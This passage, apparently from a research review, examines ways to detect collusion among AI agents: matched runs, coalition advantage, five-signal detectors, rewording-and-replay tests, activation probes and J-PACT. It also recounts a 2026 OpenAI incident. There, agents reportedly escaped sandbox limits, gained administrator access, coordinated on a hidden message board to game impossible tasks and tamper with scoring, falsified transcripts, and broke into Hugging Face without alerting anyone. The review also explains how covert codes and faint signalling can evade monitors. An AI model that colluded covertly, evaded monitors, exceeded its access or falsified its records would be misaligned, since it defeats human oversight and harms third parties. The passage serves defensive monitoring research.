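All ten agents also received the same feedback, which could align their behaviour even if they did not adapt to each other. Shifting their histories breaks both kinds of alignment, so it cannot distinguish them. Riedl therefore also compared the agents with a model of agents that do not coordinate, and reports that the main findings held. The study used a single game in which coordination was the goal, so it does not show how well these measures would detect collusion.

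### Runs with and without a chance to collude

In a laboratory, researchers can build a baseline by running the same situation without the opportunity to collude. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) did this with Liar's Bar, a game in which players bluff and challenge one another. Some agents gained access to a secret channel or secret strategic hints. The researchers compared games 1 to 19 with games 20 to 50, and split the baseline runs without these tools at the same point, in case players change their style with experience.

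The clearest change was that the colluders made far fewer challenges. They bluffed only slightly more with the secret channel, and not significantly more with the hints. A monitor looking for increased lying could have missed most of the effect, because the colluders coordinated mainly by not challenging. However, each condition had only three runs, and successive games within a run are not independent.

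*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) tested 19 models using matched runs. The agents had to divide up work, such as software tasks, to maximise a joint score. In some runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no hint that they should misuse it. The prompts and starting conditions were otherwise the same.

The researchers measured each agent's regret, which is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. They defined coalition advantage as the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. If the pair's average regret is 1 and the others' is 4, the advantage is 3, and the pair has done better than the rest by this measure.

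The private channel increased coalition advantage in 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence that most models collude when they can, because about half would show an increase by chance if the channel had no effect. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true average effect may be zero. There was clearer evidence that the channel changed the agents' messages. A second model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and its scores were significantly higher, by 0.51, with the private channel.

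Nakamura and colleagues increased the number of starting conditions for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, from 10 to 50 and found a significant rise in coalition advantage. They call this exploratory because they chose the model for its large effect in the first test.

Coalition advantage would be hard to use on a real platform. The calculation starts from a known pair, but a monitor would have to test every possible pair and allow for some scoring high by chance. The calculation also requires a known joint goal and known rewards. Rival bidders have no joint goal, and the platform doesn't know what a contract is worth to each of them.

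The timing of monitoring can matter as much as what the monitor measures. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In some committees, the researchers had secretly instructed certain members to push the worse option. A rule that only looked for votes for that option had an AUC of 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

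In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build from members' public positions caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate. Finding collusion afterwards may still be useful in an auction, where a buyer can seek compensation, but it is less useful if the damage is irreversible.

### Ghanem's design for agents run by different firms

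Ghanem proposes a detector that combines five signals. It is meant for a monitor that has access only to messages, tool calls and times, and perhaps not all of those.

| Signal | What the monitor calculates |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | How much an agent's output reveals about an outcome, such as who wins, over many runs |
| Identity shuffling | How far the real pairing of agents and outcomes departs from shuffled pairings |
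| Language | How far the frequencies of words and phrases depart from normal text in that setting |
| Timing | How regular the gaps between messages are, and how often agents act |
| Tool calls | How varied the sequences of calls and their contents are |

Identity shuffling gives a standardised score, z = (g − μ)/σ, where g is the real score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled scores. In the six-contract example, the real score is 3 and the 90 possible orders have a mean score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so z is also 3. The true chance of a score that high is 1 in 15, but a normal distribution would put it at about 1 in 740. With few records, the normal approximation can greatly exaggerate the evidence.

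Ghanem's design therefore does not take such figures at face value. A statistical model, trained on labelled examples, first combines the five signals into one score. This is meant to force colluding agents to look normal on all five signals at once to avoid detection. The monitor then scores a set of runs known to be innocent and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, 1% or 0.1% in Ghanem's case, exceed it. With 1,000 innocent runs, a 1% threshold leaves ten runs above it. A 0.1% threshold leaves only one, so its position depends on one or two unusual runs.

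This design is a proposal, and no measurements yet show that it works or how much collusion it would catch. Ghanem labels the numbers in the paper's results tables as illustrative placeholders, to be replaced once the experiments are run. According to Ghanem, an earlier detector called *Audit the Whisper* also uses mutual information and needs no access to the models, but its tests used a fixed family of hidden codes and agents without tools.

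A threshold set on innocent runs is also reliable only if new innocent runs resemble the old ones. Mohsin and Rahman found that the guaranteed false positive rate no longer held after they reworded the agents' prompts. Their monitor read the models' internal activity, but any detector with this kind of threshold has the same weakness. On a procurement platform, firms may change their prompts or models at any time without telling the operator. The operator would then need new innocent runs to reset the threshold, but might not know it.

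### The limit on any detector

Ghanem also uses established results in statistics to argue that some coordination is too slight for any detector to find. If α is the false positive rate, the share of colluding cases that a detector catches cannot exceed

α + √(ε/2)

where ε is the relative entropy between innocent and coordinated behaviour, a measure of how different they look in the monitor's records. It is

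ε = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x)/q(x)]

where p(x) is how often the monitor would see x from innocent agents and q(x) is how often it would see x from coordinating ones.

Suppose an innocent builder bids low in 50% of auctions and a colluding one in 55%, and the monitor sees only whether each bid is low. Then ε is about 0.005 and √(ε/2) is 0.05. From a single auction, any detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 6% of colluders. If the monitor sees only a quarter of what the agents do, and the observations are independent, ε falls to a quarter and the limit drops to 3.5%.

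Ghanem concludes that there is always a rate of secret signalling low enough to escape a monitor that sees only behaviour, which is correct for a record of fixed length. As the record grows, however, evidence accumulates. If the auctions are independent, their values of ε add up, so after 100 auctions the total is 0.5 and the ceiling rises to 51%. A real detector may do much worse than the ceiling. Still, a faint pattern that is invisible in a month of bids could show up over several years if the colluders keep to it and the monitor can tell which bids came from the same agent. For this, Ghanem suggests using agent identifiers to link records from separate sessions.

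### Screens used against human cartels

Competition authorities and market regulators have for years searched prices and bids for signs of collusion. They use screens, which are statistical checks for patterns common in cartels. Idowu and colleagues describe how regulators of wholesale electricity markets look for price compression, where prices bunch together, and for generators that hold back capacity at the same time.

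Suppose three builders normally bid £100,000, £110,000 and £120,000 for a job. The standard deviation of these bids is about 7% of their average. If the builders later bid £118,000, £120,000 and £122,000, it falls to about 1%. The higher average and narrower spread could result from an agreement on price, or from a rise in the cost of asphalt combined with all three builders adopting the same estimating software.

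Some newer screens use machine learning. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by García Rodríguez and colleagues, in which classifiers used the distribution of bids and signs of rotation to separate collusive tenders from competitive ones. Huber and colleagues found that a screen trained in one country could work in others. Wallimann and colleagues designed screens that examine subgroups of bidders, which helps when only some of them are colluding.

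Idowu and colleagues propose that platforms for AI agents run similar checks. A separate overseer program would track prices, bids and the division of work, and flag patterns that are suspiciously stable. The calculations would carry over easily because they don't depend on who submits a bid, but the training data may not. Classifiers for human cartels learn from known cases, and a platform for AI bidders would have few of those. Agents may also settle on patterns that human cartels rarely use, or learn which patterns lead to penalties and avoid them.

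Even with human cartels, authorities don't rely on behaviour alone. Many offer immunity to the first member that confesses. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel under such a scheme, according to Idowu and colleagues. They consider a similar scheme for AI agents but note that an agent may have learned to collude without any internal representation of doing so, and so would have nothing to confess.

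### False alarms and human review

Collusion is probably rare among the groups that a monitor checks, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 groups of agents, 10 of which are colluding, and its detector catches 9 of those 10. False alarms would outnumber correct detections if the detector wrongly flagged just 10 of the other 99,990 groups.

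| False positive rate | Colluding groups flagged | Innocent groups flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

The table overstates how well a stricter detector would work, because a stricter threshold would normally also miss more of the colluding groups. A laboratory test can hide the problem of false alarms. If researchers try the same 1% detector on 100 colluding groups and 100 innocent ones, it raises 90 correct alarms and one false one, so 99% of its alarms are correct. That share is high because half of the groups in the test are colluding.

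A platform may have far more than 100,000 groups to check. The roughly 1,200 agents in the 2026 OpenAI incident form about 720,000 pairs. Even if every agent had been innocent, checking every pair at a 0.1% false positive rate would have flagged about 720 pairs.

If each alarm takes two hours to investigate, the 1% detector creates about 2,000 hours of work, roughly a year for one investigator, to find nine colluding groups. At 0.1%, the work falls to about 220 hours, or less than six weeks. A platform can also reduce the number of alarms by checking fewer groups, such as only firms that often bid against each other for expensive contracts.

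If a second, independent check also caught 90% of colluding groups and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent ones, flagging only groups that fail both would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about 10 and keep about 8 of the 9 correct ones. But two checks on the same bids are rarely independent. For example, honest builders who are busy after each win could fail both a rotation test and a test for unrealistic bids. Ownership records or crew schedules would make a better second check because they come from outside the auction.

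Idowu and colleagues recommend that the response depend on the strength of the evidence. A weak flag would lead to closer monitoring, a stronger one to an audit and perhaps limits on communication, and only strong evidence to penalties. They would also audit some agents at random, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. With the 0.1% detector, automatic penalties would penalise about eleven innocent groups for every colluding one. A platform could reasonably ask the flagged builders for their crew schedules, but barring them from the next auction would mostly punish innocent firms.

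## What does access to the models add?

Besides examining the behavioural record, a model provider can rerun an agent on an edited copy of that record to find out whether a particular message changed what the agent did. It can also read the agent's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

### Rewording a message and replaying it

Rose and colleagues assumed that a monitor usually can't test whether messages caused collusion. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) proposes a way to test something close to this using logged prompts.

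Suppose a superficial feature of the wording in one seller's messages signals to a second seller whether to keep or lower its price, while everyone else reads an ordinary remark about the market. If this code is good enough, messages with and without it look statistically identical, and a monitor that only reads them can do no better than guess. But the second seller still has to act on the code, and an investigator can measure its response.

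The investigator rewords the message without changing its meaning, which removes the code, and replays it to the second seller, the partner. The partner should now behave differently, while an outsider that doesn't know the code should behave as before. Denamganaï's outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history, but without the partner's private instructions, private channel or notes from earlier rounds, which may mention the code.

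The test measures each agent's change in behaviour as

TV(p,q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where p(a) is how often the agent takes action a after the original message and q(a) is how often it does so after the reworded one. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of actions have nothing in common.

Suppose the partner lowers its price in 80% of replays with the original message and 30% with the reworded one, and otherwise holds it. Its change is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. If the outsider's price cuts go from 40% to 35%, its change is 0.05. The difference between the two changes, 0.45, is the test's result for that message, and the investigator averages the results over many messages. Because a model's replies vary by chance, the investigator also collects two sets of replies to the original message and subtracts the estimated difference between them from each agent's change.

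The investigator needs the partner's logged prompts and the ability to send edited ones to the same model, but not the model's activations. A deployer could therefore run the test on its own agents even if it rents the model from another company. The test takes a lot of computing, though. In one part of the study, replaying 160 hours of trading took 7,360 model replies, or 46 per hour. That is practical for a pair of agents already under suspicion, but probably not for every message in a large population.

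### Five kinds of market

Denamganaï tried the test in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Trading lasted ten hours, and each seller could send the other sellers one message an hour. A script generated the speaker's messages, so neutral messages looked the same whether or not they carried a code.

There were five kinds of market, with ten of each. In the fifth, the speaker used the code and also stated an intention in plain words. This stated intention matched the code in some hours and contradicted it in others. Each row of the table is based on 40 replayed hours. The last column shows how many markets a language model flagged as collusive after reading every seller's messages.

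| Market | Gap between partner and outsider | 95% interval | Flagged from messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that agree | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
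| Code and stated intention that conflict | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | The same 9 of 10 |

The gap was large wherever the pair had a code and close to zero elsewhere. An earlier comparison, with a slightly different outsider, shows that the gap came from the partner's response to rewording. Rewording changed the partner's behaviour by 0.62 and the outsider's by 0.00.

A gap of zero would mean little if the outsider ignored every message. Denamganaï checked whether it did, using the markets where the speaker stated its intention openly. The outsider reacted, but only by 0.05, with a 95% interval that started just above zero. The replays were fairly faithful, since with an unedited prompt the partner's most common reply matched its original action in 84% of hours in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones.

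The message monitor did badly. When it read only the speaker's messages, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it read everyone's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody had told the sellers to collude, because the unscripted sellers there talked openly about price floors. A competition authority might not call those false alarms, since many cartels start with rivals discussing minimum prices.

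### What rewording cannot reveal

The test misses collusion through incentives. In the second kind of market, the two sellers shared a reward but sent only neutral messages, so there was no code for rewording to remove. The test would also miss the road builders from the earlier example if they had agreed on their rotation in advance and needed no further messages.

It also misses codes carried by meaning. If the signal is what the speaker chooses to talk about, a faithful rewording preserves it, so the partner responds as before.

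The test could also miss a convention that comes from the model's training, because the outsider runs on the same model as the partner and might follow the convention too. The gap between them would then shrink. Denamganaï suggests repeating the test with an outsider built on another company's model.

A large gap doesn't prove collusion either. Two scheduling agents with a harmless private shorthand might also react to rewording when an outsider doesn't. The test shows that one agent is using something in another's wording that outsiders can't use, but the investigator still has to find out what the agent is using it for.

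The experiment was also favourable to the test. The partner's instructions explained the code, the speaker followed a script, and neither was told about the test. Real colluders might expect to be replayed, or confirm that a message is genuine before acting on it. The published gaps pool hours from ten markets, so they don't show how often the test would be right about a single pair of agents.

### Reading activations with a linear probe

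A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations instead of its words. Researchers collect activations from agents they know are colluding and agents they know are honest, then calculate the weights that best separate the two groups. To score a new agent, they multiply each of its activations by the corresponding weight and add up the results.

Real models have thousands of activations at each step, but this example uses two. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activations of 2 and 1 scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. An agent with activations of 0.5 and −0.5 scores −0.1, so the first agent looks more like the colluders in the training data.

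One high score may just mean that an agent is unusual, so Rose and colleagues tested five ways of using activations from a whole group.

| Method | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the group |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier's verdict on how the scores are spread |
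| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier's verdict on all the agents' activations, arranged from the highest-scoring agent to the lowest |
| Activation Alignment | How similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all pairs |

Suppose four agents score 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.0. Peak Suspicion gives 2.0 and Deception Split gives 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. If the scores are instead 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, Peak Suspicion is still 2.0, but Deception Split falls to 1.0 because only one agent stands out. Deception Split works best when the investigator knows how many agents are colluding, which is rare outside a laboratory. Rose and colleagues know of no method that is best for every group size and signal strength.

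### NARCBench

To test these methods, Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark first published in April 2026. Each run has four agents. In collusion runs, two of them receive secret instructions to work together and can talk privately before the group meets. In control runs, all four are honest.

The benchmark has three parts. Core consists of 50 committee decisions in 17 fields, such as which of two patients should receive a liver transplant. The researchers trained the probes on Core and then tested them on the other two parts without retraining. Transfer has six kinds of task with different structures, including reviewing code, recommending shares and writing news. Stego is a blackjack game in which one colluder tracks the cards and hides the count in casual conversation, and the other uses it to decide how much to bet.

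All four models in the study were open-weight. On Core, the best method for each model had an AUC of 1.00. The table shows the AUCs of the best and worst of the five methods on the other two parts, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Transfer, best | Transfer, worst | Stego, best | Stego, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
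| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The best figures somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice, because the researchers could see which method had worked. An operator facing a new kind of collusion would have to choose a method in advance. Activation Alignment was the best method for GPT-OSS on both parts but the worst for Qwen3 on Transfer.

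Even with Llama, where detection worked best, the top method caught only 38% of the Transfer collusion runs at a false positive rate of 1%. On Stego, one method caught every collusion run with no false alarms, but there were only 20 control runs. That result is compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 14%, which is far too high for a platform where nearly all groups are innocent.

The researchers also asked language models to find the blackjack colluders by reading the conversation. Qwen3 caught 1 of 20. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones. After seeing examples of similar card-counting schemes, Claude caught all 20 with no false alarms. It caught 11 when the examples came from the committees, which is closer to what the probes had. A monitor can therefore detect collusion from the text if it has examples of the kind of scheme to expect.

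It is unclear whether the probes detect coordination. The colluders' secret instructions are still in their prompts when the researchers read their activations, so a probe may only be detecting that an agent has instructions to deceive. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent simpler shortcuts by varying the instructions, making some honest agents aggressive and giving all four agents the same final question. They also trained a control probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But none of those agents had secret instructions, so the control doesn't rule out that the probes are detecting the instructions.

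### Collusion that nobody instructed

This uncertainty matters because agents that start colluding on their own have no such instructions. Rose and colleagues therefore tried their probes in a setting that Shi and colleagues had designed. Two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A software fault stops them from sending enough of the work for a proper check, but they sometimes approve it anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive.

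Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' explanations and found the coordination stated in only 2 of those 229 rounds. But the agents may not have been coordinating. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may simply have shown poor judgement. The researchers also counted rounds in which only one agent misbehaved, although their definition of collusion requires at least two.

The probes did much worse here than on instructed collusion. Sorted Concatenation had an AUC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64. The other three methods scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. They included the two that had scored highest on Transfer for Qwen3, the model in this test.

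A second test imitated the shared message board in the 2026 OpenAI incident. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution for others to use. The AUCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but with so few cases they could easily have been different. The researchers had also trained the probes on one model and applied them to another with activations of a different size, so they had to discard some of the numbers.

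### A method that needs no labelled examples

Probes are trained on examples of collusion, which exist only for schemes that somebody has already thought of. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, November 2026) presents a method called J-PACT (Jacobian Pair Contrast) that needs no such examples. It searches for two agents whose activations are more similar to each other than to the rest of the group's.

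The method relies on the Jacobian lens, a tool by Gurnee and colleagues that translates activations from the middle of a model into words the model is likely to produce. To build the lens, researchers measure how small changes in the middle of the model affect its final layer and average the results over many prompts. The lens can describe an agent's activations as a weighted list of up to 25 words.

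J-PACT compares these lists. For each word, it calculates

r = √(zᵢ × zⱼ) − m

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the word's shares of the total weight in the two agents' lists. The first term measures how strongly the pair shares the word. The second, m, is the average of the same measure over every pairing of one of these two agents with somebody else. J-PACT treats a negative result as zero.

Suppose "conceal" has a share of 0.04 for agents A and B but 0.01 for C and D. A and B share it at √(0.04 × 0.04) = 0.04, and each of them shares it with C or D at √(0.04 × 0.01) = 0.02. The result for A and B is the difference, 0.02. If "contract" has a share of 0.05 for all four agents, both values are 0.05 and the result is zero. J-PACT thus removes whatever the task puts in every agent's activations, which is one kind of common cause. It then averages the results over the words that the pair shares unusually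 strongly, and over layers and turns. The group's score is the highest score of any pair in it.

Molinari and Bettineschi tested four open-weight models on NARCBench. The probe figures are averages over all five methods, so they are lower than the best results above.

| Average AUC | J-PACT | Probes trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Transfer | 0.519 | 0.729 |
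| Stego | 0.991 | 0.999 |

J-PACT was no better than guessing on Transfer because it assumes that honest agents have the same role. In a code review, two honest reviewers have more in common with each other than with the programmer, and J-PACT can flag this similarity as collusion. Transfer also had only one turn per agent. More turns helped on Core, where J-PACT's AUC rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three.

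When J-PACT detected collusion on Core, the pair it ranked highest was either the two colluders or the two honest agents in 99% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. With four agents, the method compares each pair only with the other pair, so an investigator can learn how the group divides but not which pair colluded.

The word lists give some idea of what is going on inside the agents. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 86 of 100 colluders had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their lists just before replying. With honest instructions, 33 of the same agents did too, so these words are weak evidence against any one agent. The researchers chose the words partly because they were common among the colluders, which probably exaggerates the difference.

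Altering the receiver's activations in the blackjack game gave stronger evidence. Exchanging the directions for "negative" and "hot" made the receiver read 57% of low counts as high, up from 2%. Exchanging the directions for random pairs of words had no such effect. The receiver's activations therefore contained the hidden count, and the receiver used it.

The blackjack test seems easy for anyone who can read activations. A simple score based on 18 suspicious words, including "secretly", "signal" and "scheme", perfectly separated the collusion runs from the control runs for all four models. The colluders' instructions contain several of these words, so part of the success on Stego may come from detecting those instructions.

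### From four agents to a real market

The groups in these tests are small. When Rose and colleagues ran Transfer tasks with eight Qwen3 agents, two of them colluding, the best AUC was 0.64, down from 0.88 with four agents. The AUC for blackjack stayed near 1.00. Nobody has reported results for groups of hundreds, where the number of colluders would also be unknown.

J-PACT also has trouble with large conspiracies, because it needs honest agents for comparison. If all three road builders are colluding, any two of them share the same hidden concepts with the third, so subtracting what they share with the third removes the evidence.

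Agents might also learn to disguise their activations. When Rose and colleagues told agents that they were being evaluated, the average AUC of most methods fell only slightly, such as from 0.89 to 0.82 for Deception Split. They also cite later work by Das and colleagues, where probes could still rank colluders that knew about the monitoring but sometimes caught far fewer of them at a fixed threshold. Training agents to evade a monitor would be a much harder test than telling them about it.

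Every agent in these experiments ran on an open-weight model. The providers of closed models could use the same methods, but the published accuracy figures may not apply to their systems. Among the four models in NARCBench, detection worked better on the larger ones, which is encouraging, but four models are weak evidence.

The need for access is the hardest limitation to remove in a market. Rose and colleagues assume that the monitor can read every agent's activations. This is realistic for a company that runs all its own agents on an open-weight model, or for a provider whose customers all use its service, but not for three builders whose agents run on three companies' models. Activations from different models can't be compared directly, so Activation Alignment and J-PACT would not work even if the companies pooled their data.

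Peak Suspicion and Deception Split need only one score per agent, so each provider could calculate its own scores and send them to a regulator without revealing any prompts. The providers would first have to agree on a common scale, since a score of 2.0 may mean different things on different companies' probes. If a builder runs its agent on its own hardware, only the builder could supply the score.

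## What did monitoring show in the 2026 OpenAI incident?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had developed the models, ran the agents and kept their logs, so it had access that a market regulator would lack. Even so, it did not discover that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

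Two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the days around the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them access to records but did not pay them.

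### Notes in a package store

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with little or no internet access. The agents can still install software from an internal package store. In spring 2026, many of them used the same login for this store.

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. The shared login let them write to the store as well as download from it, so they didn't have to break into anything.

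By 26 May, agents had got around the restrictions on internet access, partly with information from the notes. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. This was more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

On 27 June, security software flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks which network connections on a system are open. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a working attack on a piece of software. They also found that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

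The agents kept using the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator access. Over the next two days, OpenAI replaced the store, erasing the messages, and removed the shared login from new runs. It resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board and its significance. The on-call staff had known about it for more than a week, but the information had apparently not reached anyone else.

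### The second message board

On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages in the replacement store. Removing the shared login did not prevent this because, according to Wijk and colleagues, an agent needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. At about 23:00 UTC, an agent that had concluded its ExploitGym task was impossible started the main message board by posting a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in these tests.

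Anyone who opened the board could have seen that it was organised. Agents gave themselves names, addressed each other by name and set up mailboxes. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and more computing time left took over its notes and began assigning work to others. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and the agents it chose often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

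Before the attack, the agents worked mostly on three projects meant to get passing scores on impossible tasks. They tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, alter the records of what they had done, and interfere with the scoring. They used the words "hold" and "veto" to stop each other from disrupting shared work. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. This was collusion as well as coordination, because the agents were working against the test's purpose without telling the people who ran it.

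The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Agents were looking for information there about how the scoring program worked. After one agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped their own work to help. Before the attack, 533 agents had used the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

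### How OpenAI made the connection

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual identity-related calls (requests to the systems that control who can access what) from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. This alert started the response, although OpenAI describes the agents' activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

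During the follow-up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They reported this to Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store. The two companies made the connection by comparing records, although OpenAI's transcripts (the logs of individual agents' reasoning and actions) had already recorded most of the attack.

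OpenAI then disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. The three alerts that led to investigations had come from a port sweep, an outage and unusual identity calls, not from a search for coordination.

### Which measure would have revealed it sooner?

The detectors discussed earlier need a baseline, because innocent bidders may behave alike. ExploitGym was simpler because OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, so any contact between them was a sign that something had gone wrong.

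The table lists some measures OpenAI could have used. Each date is when the evidence first existed, and a real monitor might have needed longer to raise an alarm.

| Measure | First evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Files that agents write to the package store | 20 April | An agent may write a file by accident or to test the store |
| Agents that read other agents' notes | 13 May | The monitor must be able to tell agents apart |
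| A burst of messages | Early on 9 July | It would probably miss the occasional notes of May |
| A network of who assigns work to whom | 9 July | Any agent can post under another's name |
| The share of messages about Hugging Face | 10 July | Most of the increase came during the attack |

The burst of messages would have given about two days' warning. The first or second measure could have triggered an alarm in May, but a team at OpenAI had already seen the board by then. An earlier alarm would have helped only if OpenAI also had a rule that treated contact between isolated agents as reason to stop a run.

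The shared login would have made the second measure difficult to use. If a thousand agents use one login, the store's access records list all their activity under a single user, because the login identifies the deployer but not the running agent. Wijk and colleagues had to search the agents' transcripts to find out which agent had written each message.

Drawing the assignments as a network would have made the coordinator stand out before the attack on Hugging Face. But stopping that agent might not have prevented the attack, because other agents led it.

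A search for agents that behaved alike would have been less useful. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and all or nearly all were taking the same test. Many were also stuck for the same reason. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents stuck on such tasks may all start exploring the package store without any contact between them, but the pattern still helps a monitor decide where to look. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when allowed to reason for longer, so long runs on unsolved tasks deserved the most attention.

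The mailboxes show how hard it can be to tell a common cause from a shared convention. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, and another created one about five hours later. Wijk and colleagues believe the second agent had the idea independently, because its reasoning described the mailbox as a new convention. A later agent looked at an existing mailbox and explicitly copied it. The three mailboxes would have looked much the same on the board, and only the agents' reasoning showed which of them had copied the idea.

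A test of whether colluding agents benefit, such as Nakamura and colleagues' measure of coalition advantage, could have missed this group. Some agents ruined their own runs to help others, and by 13 July the investigators had seen no general method of cheating succeed.

Counting messages has a different weakness, which is that it can miss an increase in serious cases. When OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. Detecting that increase would have required judging what the messages contained.

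Once somebody knew the board's location, a simple text search could find nearly all of the agents using it. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then searched for transcripts that mentioned the board's location and found 1,196. With both sets combined, the investigators could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent that had probably written them.

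### What a single transcript showed

Agents wrote openly about the coordination in their reasoning, rather than hiding it as bidders might with a code. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it discovered the board. By contrast, the uninstructed agents that Rose and colleagues studied almost never put their coordination into words. A monitor reading a single OpenAI agent's transcript could have discovered the message board, but would have needed many transcripts to learn how many agents were involved and who was directing them.

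Nobody could have relied on the agents to report the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and a few limited what they did for ethical reasons. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried to. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

### How reliable were the records?

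The agents wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any solution they had not found in the intended way, which gave them a reason to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated, that agents had made a command or its result look different from what really happened. The cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise. Their search missed at least one known case, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher, and they cannot rule out falsifications too subtle to notice.

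OpenAI also reports that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

These accounts are difficult to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues found false passages in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two reports may describe different sets of logs or different attempts. An intact log can also contain something false, because a logging program may accurately record a false result from another program. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to check it.

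The transcripts also had gaps because some sandboxes reset during the test, which erased part of the agent's memory and the matching part of its transcript. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from these erased periods. The package store had kept both messages, and the agent that wrote them later found them on the board but did not remember sending them.

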